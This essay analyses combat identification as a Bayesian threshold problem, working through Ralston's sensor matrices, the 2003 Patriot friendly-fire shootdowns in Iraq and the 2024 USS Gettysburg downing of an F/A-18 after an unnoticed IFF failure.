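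### Who supplies the matrices

Ralston has testers supply the sensor matrices, intelligence staff estimate the ratio of friendly to hostile traffic, and commanders judge the costs of error. Commanders consider, among other things, what the enemy aircraft may carry, how vulnerable their targets are, and the military and political consequences of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Because the thresholds depend only on the costs and the traffic ratio, and the ranking of states depends only on the sensors, staff can recompute a few thresholds when the costs or the ratio change without changing the sensor data.

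Ralston considers accurate estimates of sensor performance the most critical input and probably the most difficult to obtain. Performance varies with range, and possibly with altitude and viewing angle, so one matrix per sensor is not enough. Complete measurements are unlikely to be practical, and Ralston accepts the consensus of an expert panel as an interim substitute.

Small errors in the matrices matter because the useful entries are small. In the example, the radar-signature sensor wrongly indicates "hostile" for 5 per cent of friendly aircraft. If the true figure were 10 per cent, the ratio of 270 would halve to 135. In the theatre with 90 per cent friendly traffic, the chance that the aircraft is hostile would then be just under 94 per cent, so it would no longer meet a 95 per cent threshold. An estimate from an expert panel or a short trial could easily be wrong by this much.

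Keeping the matrices current is harder still. Ralston expects them to vary with the theatre, the forces and their training, but gives a procedure only for recomputing thresholds, not for updating the matrices. He lists changes in sensor performance over time and space among the topics for further research. Updating the matrices in wartime would require data on aircraft whose identities were later confirmed. There may be few of these, perhaps fewest for the matrices that most need revising.

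In *User-oriented Bayesian identification and its configuration* (2008), Max Krüger and Jürgen Ziegler, also at IABG, propose giving more of this work to operators. They draw on cognitive psychology and decision theory to obtain the Bayesian inputs from operational experts in a form the experts can readily supply, so that the experts can adapt the process as the scenario changes. This is needed because few officers would think of their knowledge as a table of conditional probabilities. A commander might find it easier to say how many missed enemies would be as bad as one friend shot down.

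The approach suits costs better than sensor performance. The commander judges the costs, and no test could show them to be wrong. But an operator's impression that a sensor "rarely" mistakes a friend for an enemy is an estimate of a frequency, and making it easy to enter doesn't make it more accurate. Because operators configure the system, two stations may also run the same standard with different numbers, which makes exchanging evidence more important.

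Operators also need to know how far to trust the posterior probabilities. Krüger and Kratzke (2009), in *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification*, argue that existing measures of reliability cover only selected aspects and do not fully meet operators' needs, and propose a broader set. An operator has good reason to treat a posterior of 97 per cent from well-tested matrices differently from one based on a panel's guesses, but the two look the same on a display.

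### When sensors share their errors

These calculations all multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the sensors' errors are independent given the aircraft's true identity. Ralston considers this assumption reasonable for a ground observer and an IFF transponder. It is more doubtful for a network identification, which may rest on an earlier sighting or electronic check of the same kind.

In the extreme case, the network's "hostile" merely repeats the visual observer's report. It adds no evidence, so its factor of 4 must be removed from the product. The display would still show four sources in agreement, although only three supplied evidence. The ratio falls from 270 to 67.5, below Ralston's cut-off of 81. Where 90 per cent of traffic is friendly, the chance that the aircraft is hostile falls from 97 to 88 per cent, below the 95 per cent threshold.

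More sensors make the problem worse. If all seven of Ralston's sensors gave a hostile indication, the computed ratio would be 7,200, enough to make the aircraft nearly 99 per cent likely to be hostile even where 99 per cent of traffic is friendly. But damage alone could cause a returning friendly aircraft to fail to answer IFF, stray from its assigned corridor and be missing from the network. The matrices imply that a friend would give all three indications 2 per cent of the time. If one friendly flight in twenty returned in that condition, the true figure would be at least 5 per cent, and the evidence against the aircraft would be less than half as strong as calculated.

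The NATO process handles one form of dependence by combining sources of the same type before the mapping step. Suppose that five ships interrogate the same aircraft and none gets a reply. With the invented IFF figures above, one silence has a ratio of about 7, and multiplying five such ratios would give about 15,000. That figure is far too high, because a friend with a broken transponder will be silent every time. The process instead combines the five silences first, which establishes almost for certain that the aircraft has no working transponder. The mapping matrix then accounts for the one friend in ten that has none, so the ratio can never exceed 10, however many ships interrogate the aircraft.

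This protection does not cover dependence between different types of source, such as a visual sighting and a network report derived from it. The 2009 edition of *Identification Data Combining Process* has a chapter on "fusion options regarding dependencies", so the problem was evidently known. Ralston writes that a known correlation is easy to include, but leaves the effects of partial correlation to further research. Measuring partial correlation requires trials in which all the sensors observe the same aircraft, and the number of combined states grows quickly, from 54 with four sensors to 972 with seven.

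### The assumptions inside a written rule

Ralston argues that existing written rules already contain assumptions about sensor reliability, traffic and the cost of error, but leave them unstated, so a plain rule is not necessarily safer than using matrices this uncertain. Ralston calls current procedures "rigid, stereotypical, and based on unvalidated assumptions", but accepts that experienced judgement often leads to valid conclusions.

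One of the paper's examples of a written rule can be used to test this argument. It permits engagement only if the observer or the radar signature indicates "hostile" and neither IFF nor the network indicates "friend". On the hypothetical matrices, this rule would catch 55.6 per cent of hostile aircraft and endanger 1.74 per cent of friendly ones. A computed rule that permits engagement for the eleven states with the highest likelihood ratios would catch 55.9 per cent and endanger 1.62 per cent. The computed rule is only slightly better on both counts, which suggests that the written rule was based on a good sense of which evidence matters.

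The written rule adapts much less well to the traffic. Its precision would be 78 per cent in a theatre where 90 per cent of aircraft are friendly and 24 per cent in one where 99 per cent are, and no one could tell this from its wording. The rule also permits firing when the radar signature indicates "hostile", IFF gets no reply, the network has no identification and the observer identifies the aircraft as friendly. This combination has a likelihood ratio of 8.1, so the aircraft has a 47 per cent chance of being hostile in the first theatre and about an 8 per cent chance in the second. Firing in the second theatre would make sense only if letting an enemy through were more than twelve times as bad as shooting down a friend, and few commanders would sign an order that openly stated that weighting.

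The written rule's ban on firing at any aircraft that answers IFF correctly is still worth keeping. The computed eleven-state rule includes two states in which the aircraft has answered correctly. Adding the ban would lower the computed rule's catch rate by 1.4 percentage points, but it would prevent errors in the other sensors' matrices from leading the system to declare an aircraft hostile after a valid reply.

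## Broad criteria among 41,000 friendly sorties: Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a written rule that did not account for local air traffic contributed to the deaths of two British airmen. A US Army battery in Kuwait fired a Patriot surface-to-air missile at their Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, as it returned from a mission over Iraq. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The public record describes rules for that classification, but no probability score and no order to hold fire below a given level of confidence. Any percentage attached to the decision was therefore calculated later.

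### The loss of ZG710

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. An IFF interrogation brought no reply. The track now met all the classification criteria, and the crew fired in self-defence. ZG710 had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base and was at 17,938 feet when the Patriot missile hit. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

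IFF has several modes. Mode 4 is encrypted, while Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. The Board thought the most likely cause was a power supply failure, which might not have shown up in the cockpit. It concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

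The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the Board counted this as a contributory factor. A Mode 1 reply might have saved the aircraft if only Mode 4 had failed, but loading the codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the whole IFF set. The Ministry's summary leaves open which fault occurred.

The crew also knew little about the airspace around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board considered that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

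### Criteria as a threshold

Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Ministry has not published the limits, but such criteria amount to several cut-offs applied together. Someone has to decide, for example, how fast and how steeply an object must be moving to count as a missile. Widening those limits has the same effect as lowering the cut-off on a score, because the system catches more missiles but also mistakes more aircraft for missiles.

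The criteria in the battery's computer were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Board wanted them "much tauter" and fitted to the known threat from Iraq. Suppose one missile dives fast and steeply, and another flies more slowly at a shallower angle. Criteria that cover both must include the slower speeds and shallower angles. If the enemy has only the fast missile, including those speeds and angles catches no additional missiles and endangers every friendly aircraft that flies like the slow one. Narrower criteria would then protect friendly aircraft without detecting fewer missiles, provided that intelligence about the enemy's stocks was correct.

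ZG710's flight profile was also normal for a friendly aircraft. The crew followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to base. Scott McCarthy's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), describes the manoeuvre as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the airfield and then dives towards the runway. Other friendly aircraft presumably descended the same way. If so, they regularly flew the profile that the criteria associated with a missile, and only a working transponder kept them from being classified as one. The Board noted that ZG710 might have taken a different route if the planners had considered the positions of the Patriot batteries.

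McCarthy examines each level of command in turn to find out why its safeguards did not prevent the accident. This method is useful here because most of the equipment worked as intended, including the interrogator and the computer, which applied its criteria correctly. The known equipment fault was on the aircraft. McCarthy blames battalion headquarters for failing to order narrower criteria and the combined headquarters for having no adequate policy on them. McCarthy also says the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand if told to, but gives no source for this, and the Ministry's summary does not mention it. If this is right, the Army could have changed the effective cut-off in the field without waiting for new software.

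### What waiting would have done

The Board found that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. A diving aircraft can look like a missile for a while, but it has to level out to land.

A short wait can make it much clearer whether a track is a missile, as these invented figures show. Suppose a track has an even chance of being a missile when it first meets the criteria. Over the next 20 seconds, nine in ten aircraft would stop matching the missile profile, but only one in a hundred missiles would. If the track still matches after that time, its odds of being a missile rise by a factor of 9.9, to a 91 per cent chance. If it no longer matches, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Requiring a track to match for a minimum time therefore sets a threshold too. Patriot crews had learned to keep that time short, because the Army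 trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

It is less clear whether the crew had time to wait, because the sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Board said about one minute. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system. Neither explains the figure, and they may be counting from different moments. The crew could have waited 20 seconds if the Board is right, but not if Hawley is. If the track had been a real missile, a battery that waited too long could have lost its radar and left the troops it was protecting exposed to ballistic missiles.

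### A Navy jet and an Air Force jet

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made all three groups of operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

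In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley gives a different account of the launch. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

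The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to order a launch, but both give reason to treat the batteries' agreement as weaker evidence. As with Ralston's sensors, a second report adds little if the same aircraft or the same interference misled both batteries. The operators' rising confidence would have been reasonable only if the batteries were unlikely to make the same mistake.

In the third incident, on 24 March, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The battery had locked its radar on to the aircraft in preparation for firing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and responded with an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the battery's radar but caused no reported US casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The encounter gave other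 Patriot crews some reason to take an anti-radiation missile on their displays seriously, even though this one was American.

The count of aircraft shot down leaves out close calls. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth's account of allied aircrews who manoeuvred hard, released radar-confusing chaff and called controllers to make a Patriot battery break its radar lock. A battery can lock on to an aircraft without firing, and nobody has published a count of these episodes, but they suggest that the two shootdowns understate how often the system treated friendly aircraft as targets.

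### Four thousand friends to one enemy

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported 41,000 coalition sorties during the 30-day campaign. In that time, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Board's task force rated eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success. It put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1.

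If a commander had ordered crews to fire only at 95 per cent confidence, the evidence would have had to turn odds of 4,000 to 1 against an object being hostile into odds of 19 to 1 in favour. By the base-rate correction, that requires a likelihood ratio of 4,000 × 19, or 76,000. Even if every enemy missile met the classification criteria, no more than one friendly aircraft in 76,000 could meet them. The strongest indications from Ralston's four hypothetical sensors have a ratio of 270, giving a 6 per cent chance that the object was hostile. Adding Ralston's three other sources raises the ratio to 7,200 and the chance to 64 per cent.

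Sorties are only a stand-in for the tracks that crews saw. One flight could pass through several batteries' coverage and appear as a new track each time, and another might never come within range. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 Patriot units deployed, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. More than one battery could also observe the same enemy missile, so a count of tracks might give a ratio above or below 4,000 to 1. The table, whose last two rows use invented figures, shows how the required evidence changes with the count.

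| Basis of the count | Friends per enemy | Likelihood ratio needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The Defense Science Board's rounded ratio | 4,000 | 76,000 |
| 41,000 sorties and the nine missiles engaged | 4,556 | 86,600 |
| 41,000 sorties and 15 missiles, including six not engaged | 2,733 | 51,900 |
| One sortie in ten within range, nine missiles | 456 | 8,700 |
| One minute of a missile attack: 40 aircraft, one missile | 40 | 760 |

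*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Wade Boese's report for the Arms Control Association, lists six missiles that Patriot crews did not fire at because of where they were going to land. Including them changes the answer much less than timing does. A campaign average is a poor guide to the chance that a track is hostile during a particular minute, and a reliable warning of an Iraqi launch would have justified firing on much weaker evidence than crews would have needed on a quiet night.

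US Patriot units made eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so precision was 82 per cent. The false hostile rate per friendly sortie was only 2 in 41,000, or about 0.005 per cent. A specification that limited false hostile declarations to one in 10,000 friendly sorties would have seemed strict, and Patriot would have met it. But a requirement for 95 per cent precision would have allowed no friendly losses in this campaign, since even one alongside the nine missiles would have reduced precision to 90 per cent.

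Eleven engagements are too few to estimate precision reliably. If each were an independent trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 48 to 98 per cent. Even so, three deaths were reason enough to investigate, and Hawley reports that the general in charge of air defence at Fort Bliss considered the 18 per cent share of friendly engagements unacceptable.

The combined figure also doesn't show how the two labels differed. Patriot units engaged ten objects as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were. The only object they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. Boese's list of the weapons that Iraq fired contains ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missiles. The ratio of 4,000 to 1 therefore understates the odds against that label, because every anti-radiation classification is wrong when the enemy fires none of those missiles,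 however closely the track matches the criteria.

### Trust and training

Misclassification was a known problem before the war. Hawley writes that operational tests had revealed it, but that software upgrades did not fully address it and operator training did not cover it. According to Boese, Patriot also targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint exercise in March 2000, and another exercise in April 2002 included simulated engagements of friendly forces.

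Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent much of 2004 reviewing the two shootdowns at the Army's request, reading the inquiry reports, interviewing specialists and watching crews train. They found that after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had taught crews to trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of what an Army inquiry called "rote drills", and inexperienced soldiers often filled key positions. The British Board also criticised the training for concentrating on generic threats and neglecting both the Iraqi threat and how to recognise a false alarm.

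The Army had assumed that operators would catch the system's classification errors, but Hawley reports that nobody had tested this. An operator's approval is evidence that the system is right only if the operator refuses more often when it is wrong. If operators approve 99 per cent of proposed engagements whether the target is a missile or an aircraft, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the decision is no safer than an automatic launch. If they approved 95 per cent of engagements against missiles and 10 per cent of those against aircraft, the ratio would be 9.5. Hawley similarly argues in *Patriot Wars* that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

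In that paper, Hawley recalls a contractor's engineer saying that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit and a missed warhead could destroy a city, so a readiness to fire made sense. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft. The recollection does not show that any particular limit was carried over, but it illustrates how a system can inherit a threshold chosen for different base rates and different consequences of error.

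The evidence on trust comes from a case study, so it cannot show how many shootdowns better training would have prevented. Nor was Hawley a neutral observer, having warned the Army in 1992 against relying on automatic mode. But that warning predates the shootdowns by a decade, which protects it from hindsight, and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. (Experiments with soldiers have tested reliance on identification aids more directly.)

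### Remedies and missed missiles

The British Board proposed the simplest remedy, which was to fit the anti-radiation criteria to Iraq's arsenal. This would have protected friendly aircraft without exposing batteries to any missile Iraq was known to have. But if the intelligence was wrong, the first unfamiliar missile might reach the radar. McCarthy recognises this difficulty and wants criteria broad enough to catch a variety of missiles without producing false alarms, though no criteria can fully achieve both if some missiles and aircraft fly in similar ways.

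Tightening the criteria for ballistic missiles is harder to justify. Suppose a change would have prevented nine in ten friendly shootdowns but let one of the nine Iraqi missiles through. On the 2003 figures, it would have saved 1.8 aircraft on average. That is worthwhile only if a missile getting through is less than 1.8 times as bad as losing an aircraft. Commanders in 2003 feared chemical warheads, and a missile headed for a crowded camp could easily have been worse than that. The case for tighter criteria is therefore strongest where they would exclude only missiles the enemy does not have.

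More operator control has a similar drawback. The Defense Science Board recommended it but accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic system. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, went further in the Los Angeles Times, calling for "much more restrictive rules of engagement" if crews could not tell missiles from aircraft.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force tried a severe version of this by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved. Hawley considers this unworkable against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too soon to ask permission. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in the campaign, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against them.

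In theory, better IFF offers the largest gain. An enemy missile never replies, so the likelihood ratio of silence is one divided by the share of friendly aircraft that fail to reply. If one in twenty fails, silence has a ratio of 20, and the flight profile must supply a further factor of 3,800 to reach 76,000. If one in a thousand fails, silence has a ratio of 1,000, and the profile needs to supply only 76. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

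But the more reliable IFF is, the more strongly a missing reply suggests an enemy, which increases the danger to a friendly aircraft with an unnoticed fault. Two recommendations from the head of RAF Strike Command therefore matter as much as reliability. One was that every aircraft complete an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and the other was that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Tornado crew had procedures for flying without IFF but could not use them because they did not know it had failed.

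The Defense Science Board also wanted safe return corridors, which would help even an aircraft with no working transponder. These keep friendly aircraft on routes where battery crews expect them, and crews need not be slower to fire at anything outside the corridors. But an enemy who learns the routes can use them too.

### Patriot since 2003

The Army's first major software response, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), was written partly to correct the faults seen in Iraq and went through an operational test in 2006. Hawley, who took part, reports that shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Lost tracks, incorrectly matched tracks and network failures all recurred. These were exercises, however, and testers often make conditions harder than crews would normally meet.

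The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It has the same effect as keeping launchers on standby, without the disadvantages. With it, the order to bring the launchers to ready would not by itself have caused a missile to be fired at the F/A-18. The setting would probably have helped the Tornado less, because the operators who attacked it believed they were defending themselves and chose to fire.

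Training also changed. Instructors now use incidents like those of 2003 and teach crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017 Hawley still considered the courses too short and found that the Army moved soldiers on before they became proficient. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot engagements.

In ground tests of a later build, PDB-6.5, Patriot misclassified some targets, engaged some it should have left alone and failed to engage others it should have attacked, according to *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, a Pentagon test report covering 2009. Moving a cut-off would have reduced one kind of engagement error only by increasing the other.

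PDB-8, which finished operational testing in November 2017, included improvements to combat identification, measures against false tracks and a newer form of IFF, Mode 5. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, rated its effectiveness as comparable to or better than its predecessor's, but also found continuing training shortfalls and new problems in how operators and equipment worked together. The detailed results are classified, so the public cannot tell how often the system still misclassifies an aircraft as a missile.

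Mode 5 includes a final interrogation just before a weapon is fired, which DOT&E says an aircraft's transponder can answer even in standby. This would protect a crew who had left the transponder on the wrong setting, but presumably would not have protected ZG710 if the power supply had failed.

The Army is also connecting Patriot's radars and launchers to a wider network that combines data from many sensors. The US Government Accountability Office's *Patriot Modernization* (2016) lists the limited ability to accurately classify and identify aircraft and missiles among the Army's high-priority gaps in air defence. The network should give commanders more time to decide and let the software compare conflicting classifications. Such a network would have addressed the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado. The F/A-18 is a harder case, because the batteries and the command centre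 were already sharing information and agreed on the wrong answer. A network can correct such an error only if at least one of its sensors is not subject to the same mistake and the software gives that sensor's evidence enough weight.

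## A friend-or-foe system that failed unnoticed: USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the crew of the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg, in the Red Sea, mistook two American F/A-18F Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels. The cruiser shot down one jet and narrowly missed the other. All four aviators survived. The ship had a fault in the equipment that sends IFF queries or displays the replies. Such a fault can hide all friendly aircraft at once, while a broken transponder, the probable fault on the Tornado in 2003, hides only the aircraft carrying it.

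The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025. Published accounts of it mention neither a probability score nor an order to wait for a given level of confidence, so the percentages below are illustrative.

### Two jets coming in to land

The aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman had launched its first strike on Houthi targets that evening, and the Houthis responded sooner than the crews expected. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defence. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called up the chain of command to voice concern, Air Force Times reports. Later, observers aboard the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed, although several fighters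 and tankers and an E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft were still flying.

*Anatomy of a Fratricide*, by Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, reconstructs the last minutes from the Navy's report. At 23:23 GMT the cruiser detected two incoming tracks. A minute later it announced an engagement and fired, in what its crew took to be self-defence. The target was a Super Hornet fitted as a tanker, descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots. The jet's crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. About 40 seconds later the cruiser went through the same steps against a second jet, five nautical miles behind the first. It also targeted a third but did not fire.

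The first crew assumed the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The second crew accelerated and saw the other missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. But the Associated Press reports that the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact, which would mean somebody aboard had recognised the mistake within seconds.

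### What had degraded, and who knew

Several systems that could have identified the jets were working badly that night.

| System | What it contributes | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Replies from friendly transponders | Old replies left on the display, encrypted Mode 5 replies missing, replies not matched to shared tracks |
| Link 16 | Shared tracks, and friendly aircraft's reports of their own position and identity | Frequent losses, an outage from about 18:00 to 21:00 GMT, and a fault affecting the position reports |
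| SPY-1 radar | The cruiser's own tracks | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the engagements |
| E-2D Hawkeye | A radar view from above | Problems with the aircraft's radar |

Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets the cruiser share tracks and identifications with other units. Shukla writes that in the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day, although the design specification allows none. In the last five hours before the shootdown, the IFF system failed five times, and operators reset it each time. Nobody reported this to the strike group, although its standing orders required every US ship to have fully working IFF.

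The people on watch at 23:23 did not know everything in the log. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning. The Super Hornets appeared to them as unknown contacts. Several watchstanders told investigators that IFF failed frequently, but they could have known this without knowing that it had failed this time. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

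### One symbol, two probabilities

A missing reply is evidence of an enemy only if the system would have shown a friend's reply. Suppose one track in five is hostile, hostile objects never reply, and friendly aircraft fail to reply 2 per cent of the time when the system works. Of 1,000 tracks, 200 are hostile and silent, and 16 of the 800 friendly ones are also silent. A silent track therefore has a 200 in 216 chance of being hostile, or about 93 per cent.

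Now suppose the ship has stopped displaying replies. All 1,000 tracks appear silent, so a silent track has only a 20 per cent chance of being hostile, which is the base rate. The operator sees the same symbol for a silent track whether or not the ship is displaying replies.

With IFF down, the probability of "no reply" from a friend in the sensor matrix rises from 0.02 to 1, and the likelihood ratio falls from 50 to 1. To lift a silent track over a 95 per cent firing threshold, the rest of the evidence needs a ratio of only 1.5 when IFF is working, but 76 when it is down. An object descending towards a carrier during an attack might easily supply a ratio of 1.5.

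If a second identification system also fails unnoticed, the error grows. Suppose 5 per cent of friendly aircraft are missing from a working Link 16 network, independently of their IFF. A track absent from both systems would then have a 99.6 per cent chance of being hostile if both were working, but still 20 per cent if both had failed. An operator who trusted the failed systems would be more confident than with IFF alone, but no more likely to be right.

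The published accounts do not say how long each of the five IFF failures in five hours lasted. If each lasted six minutes, the cruiser's IFF was down a tenth of the time. Someone who knew this, but not whether the system was working at that moment, should have given a single silent track a 68 per cent chance of being hostile. More silent tracks, with no replies from anyone, should have lowered that figure, because they would have made a fault on the ship more likely.

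| Tracks in view, all silent | Chance that IFF is down | Chance that any one track is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 68% |
| 2 | 70% | 41% |
| 3 | 92% | 26% |

The cruiser targeted three friendly aircraft that night. On these figures, the third silent track was a reason to doubt the display, although an anxious crew might well have taken it for a third missile. The table assumes that whether one track is hostile doesn't depend on the others. Missiles often arrive in groups, so two or three silent tracks together are weaker evidence of a fault than the table suggests.

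A quicker check is to look at an aircraft already known to be friendly, such as the Hawkeye. If the display showed no reply from it, the chance that IFF was down would rise from 10 to 85 per cent. But this would catch only a general failure, and some of the Gettysburg's faults were in matching replies to tracks, which could have hidden one aircraft while leaving another correctly marked.

### The case against the decision to fire

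The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given all the information he had, and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they also found watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it.

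Outsiders cannot weigh that evidence themselves. The Navy redacted this investigation more heavily than the other three it released that day, and although The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" indicating that the jets were friendly, the public accounts do not list them. For example, the tanker had checked in with the carrier's controllers, but it is unclear whether anyone told the cruiser.

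The captain's decision can be partly defended. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial account written before the investigation came out, says that ships under attack have to engage anything "not positively identified as friendly", with a Mode 5 reply as the last check before firing. Under such a rule, a missing reply removes the last obstacle to firing, whatever the reason it is missing. The relative harm of the two possible errors could also justify a low threshold. If letting a missile through to a crowded ship is more than four times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, the cost rule favours firing even when the probability that the contact is a missile is only 20 per cent.

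But that calculation compares firing with never firing. The crew could also have waited a little or asked the carrier about the tracks, and a short delay does little harm if it is likely to settle the question. So if the investigators were right that the crew had enough time, a low threshold does not excuse the first shot.

The second shot is harder to judge. The investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped it, and they found that the battle watch captain gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. But the launches were only about 40 seconds apart, so even a prompt order might have come too late. The strike group used "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own authority unless a superior objects. The superiors did not know about the cruiser's IFF failures, so they had less reason to object.

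### Drift, procedure and command

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of integrated training, "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up insistently when something looks wrong) and cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention IFF. Officials speaking to reporters the same day put more emphasis on the equipment. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF interoperability fault "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the board. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system, which many other warships also use, but the officials did not say how much of that went to IFF.

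The IFF fault fits the definition of calibration drift, a loss of calibration over time, because a sensor failure changed the chance that a missing reply meant an enemy. The drift was unusual because the system kept failing and recovering, so a missing reply could mean a 93 per cent chance of an enemy one minute and a 20 per cent chance a few minutes later. A fixed recalibration cannot correct for this, since averaging over good and bad periods would give the 68 per cent calculated above, which is wrong for both. The watch needed to know whether the equipment was working at the time.

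Much of that information was aboard. The log had recorded the failures for a week, and operators had reset the system five times that evening. The software caused the failures, but people kept trusting the display because the crew did not tell the next shift or the strike group about them. Breaking Defense reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. That criticism is fairer to those who knew about the resets than to an operator who had just come on watch and had heard nothing.

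If the crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, they were also working with the wrong base rate, an error that had little to do with sensors. Someone who believed that nine in ten of the remaining tracks were hostile would give any one of them a 90 per cent chance of being hostile before checking IFF. Working IFF would probably still have prevented the shootdown, since a valid reply would have contradicted that belief, but with IFF down, the belief and the missing replies appeared to confirm each other.

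The mistaken belief is easier to understand given that the cruiser and the carrier had operated together on only seven of the previous 45 days. Shukla writes that the cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, and that the slides left out the plan for the defensive fighters. Officers on the carrier controlled those fighters while the Gettysburg controlled the missiles, so each side needed to know what the other was doing.

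The fault was fleet-wide, and more than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting, yet Business Insider describes this as the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea campaign. This suggests that the fault alone was seldom enough to cause a shootdown. But nobody has published how often IFF failed on the other ships, or how often friendly aircraft flew towards them while it was down, so those ships may have been either better run or lucky.

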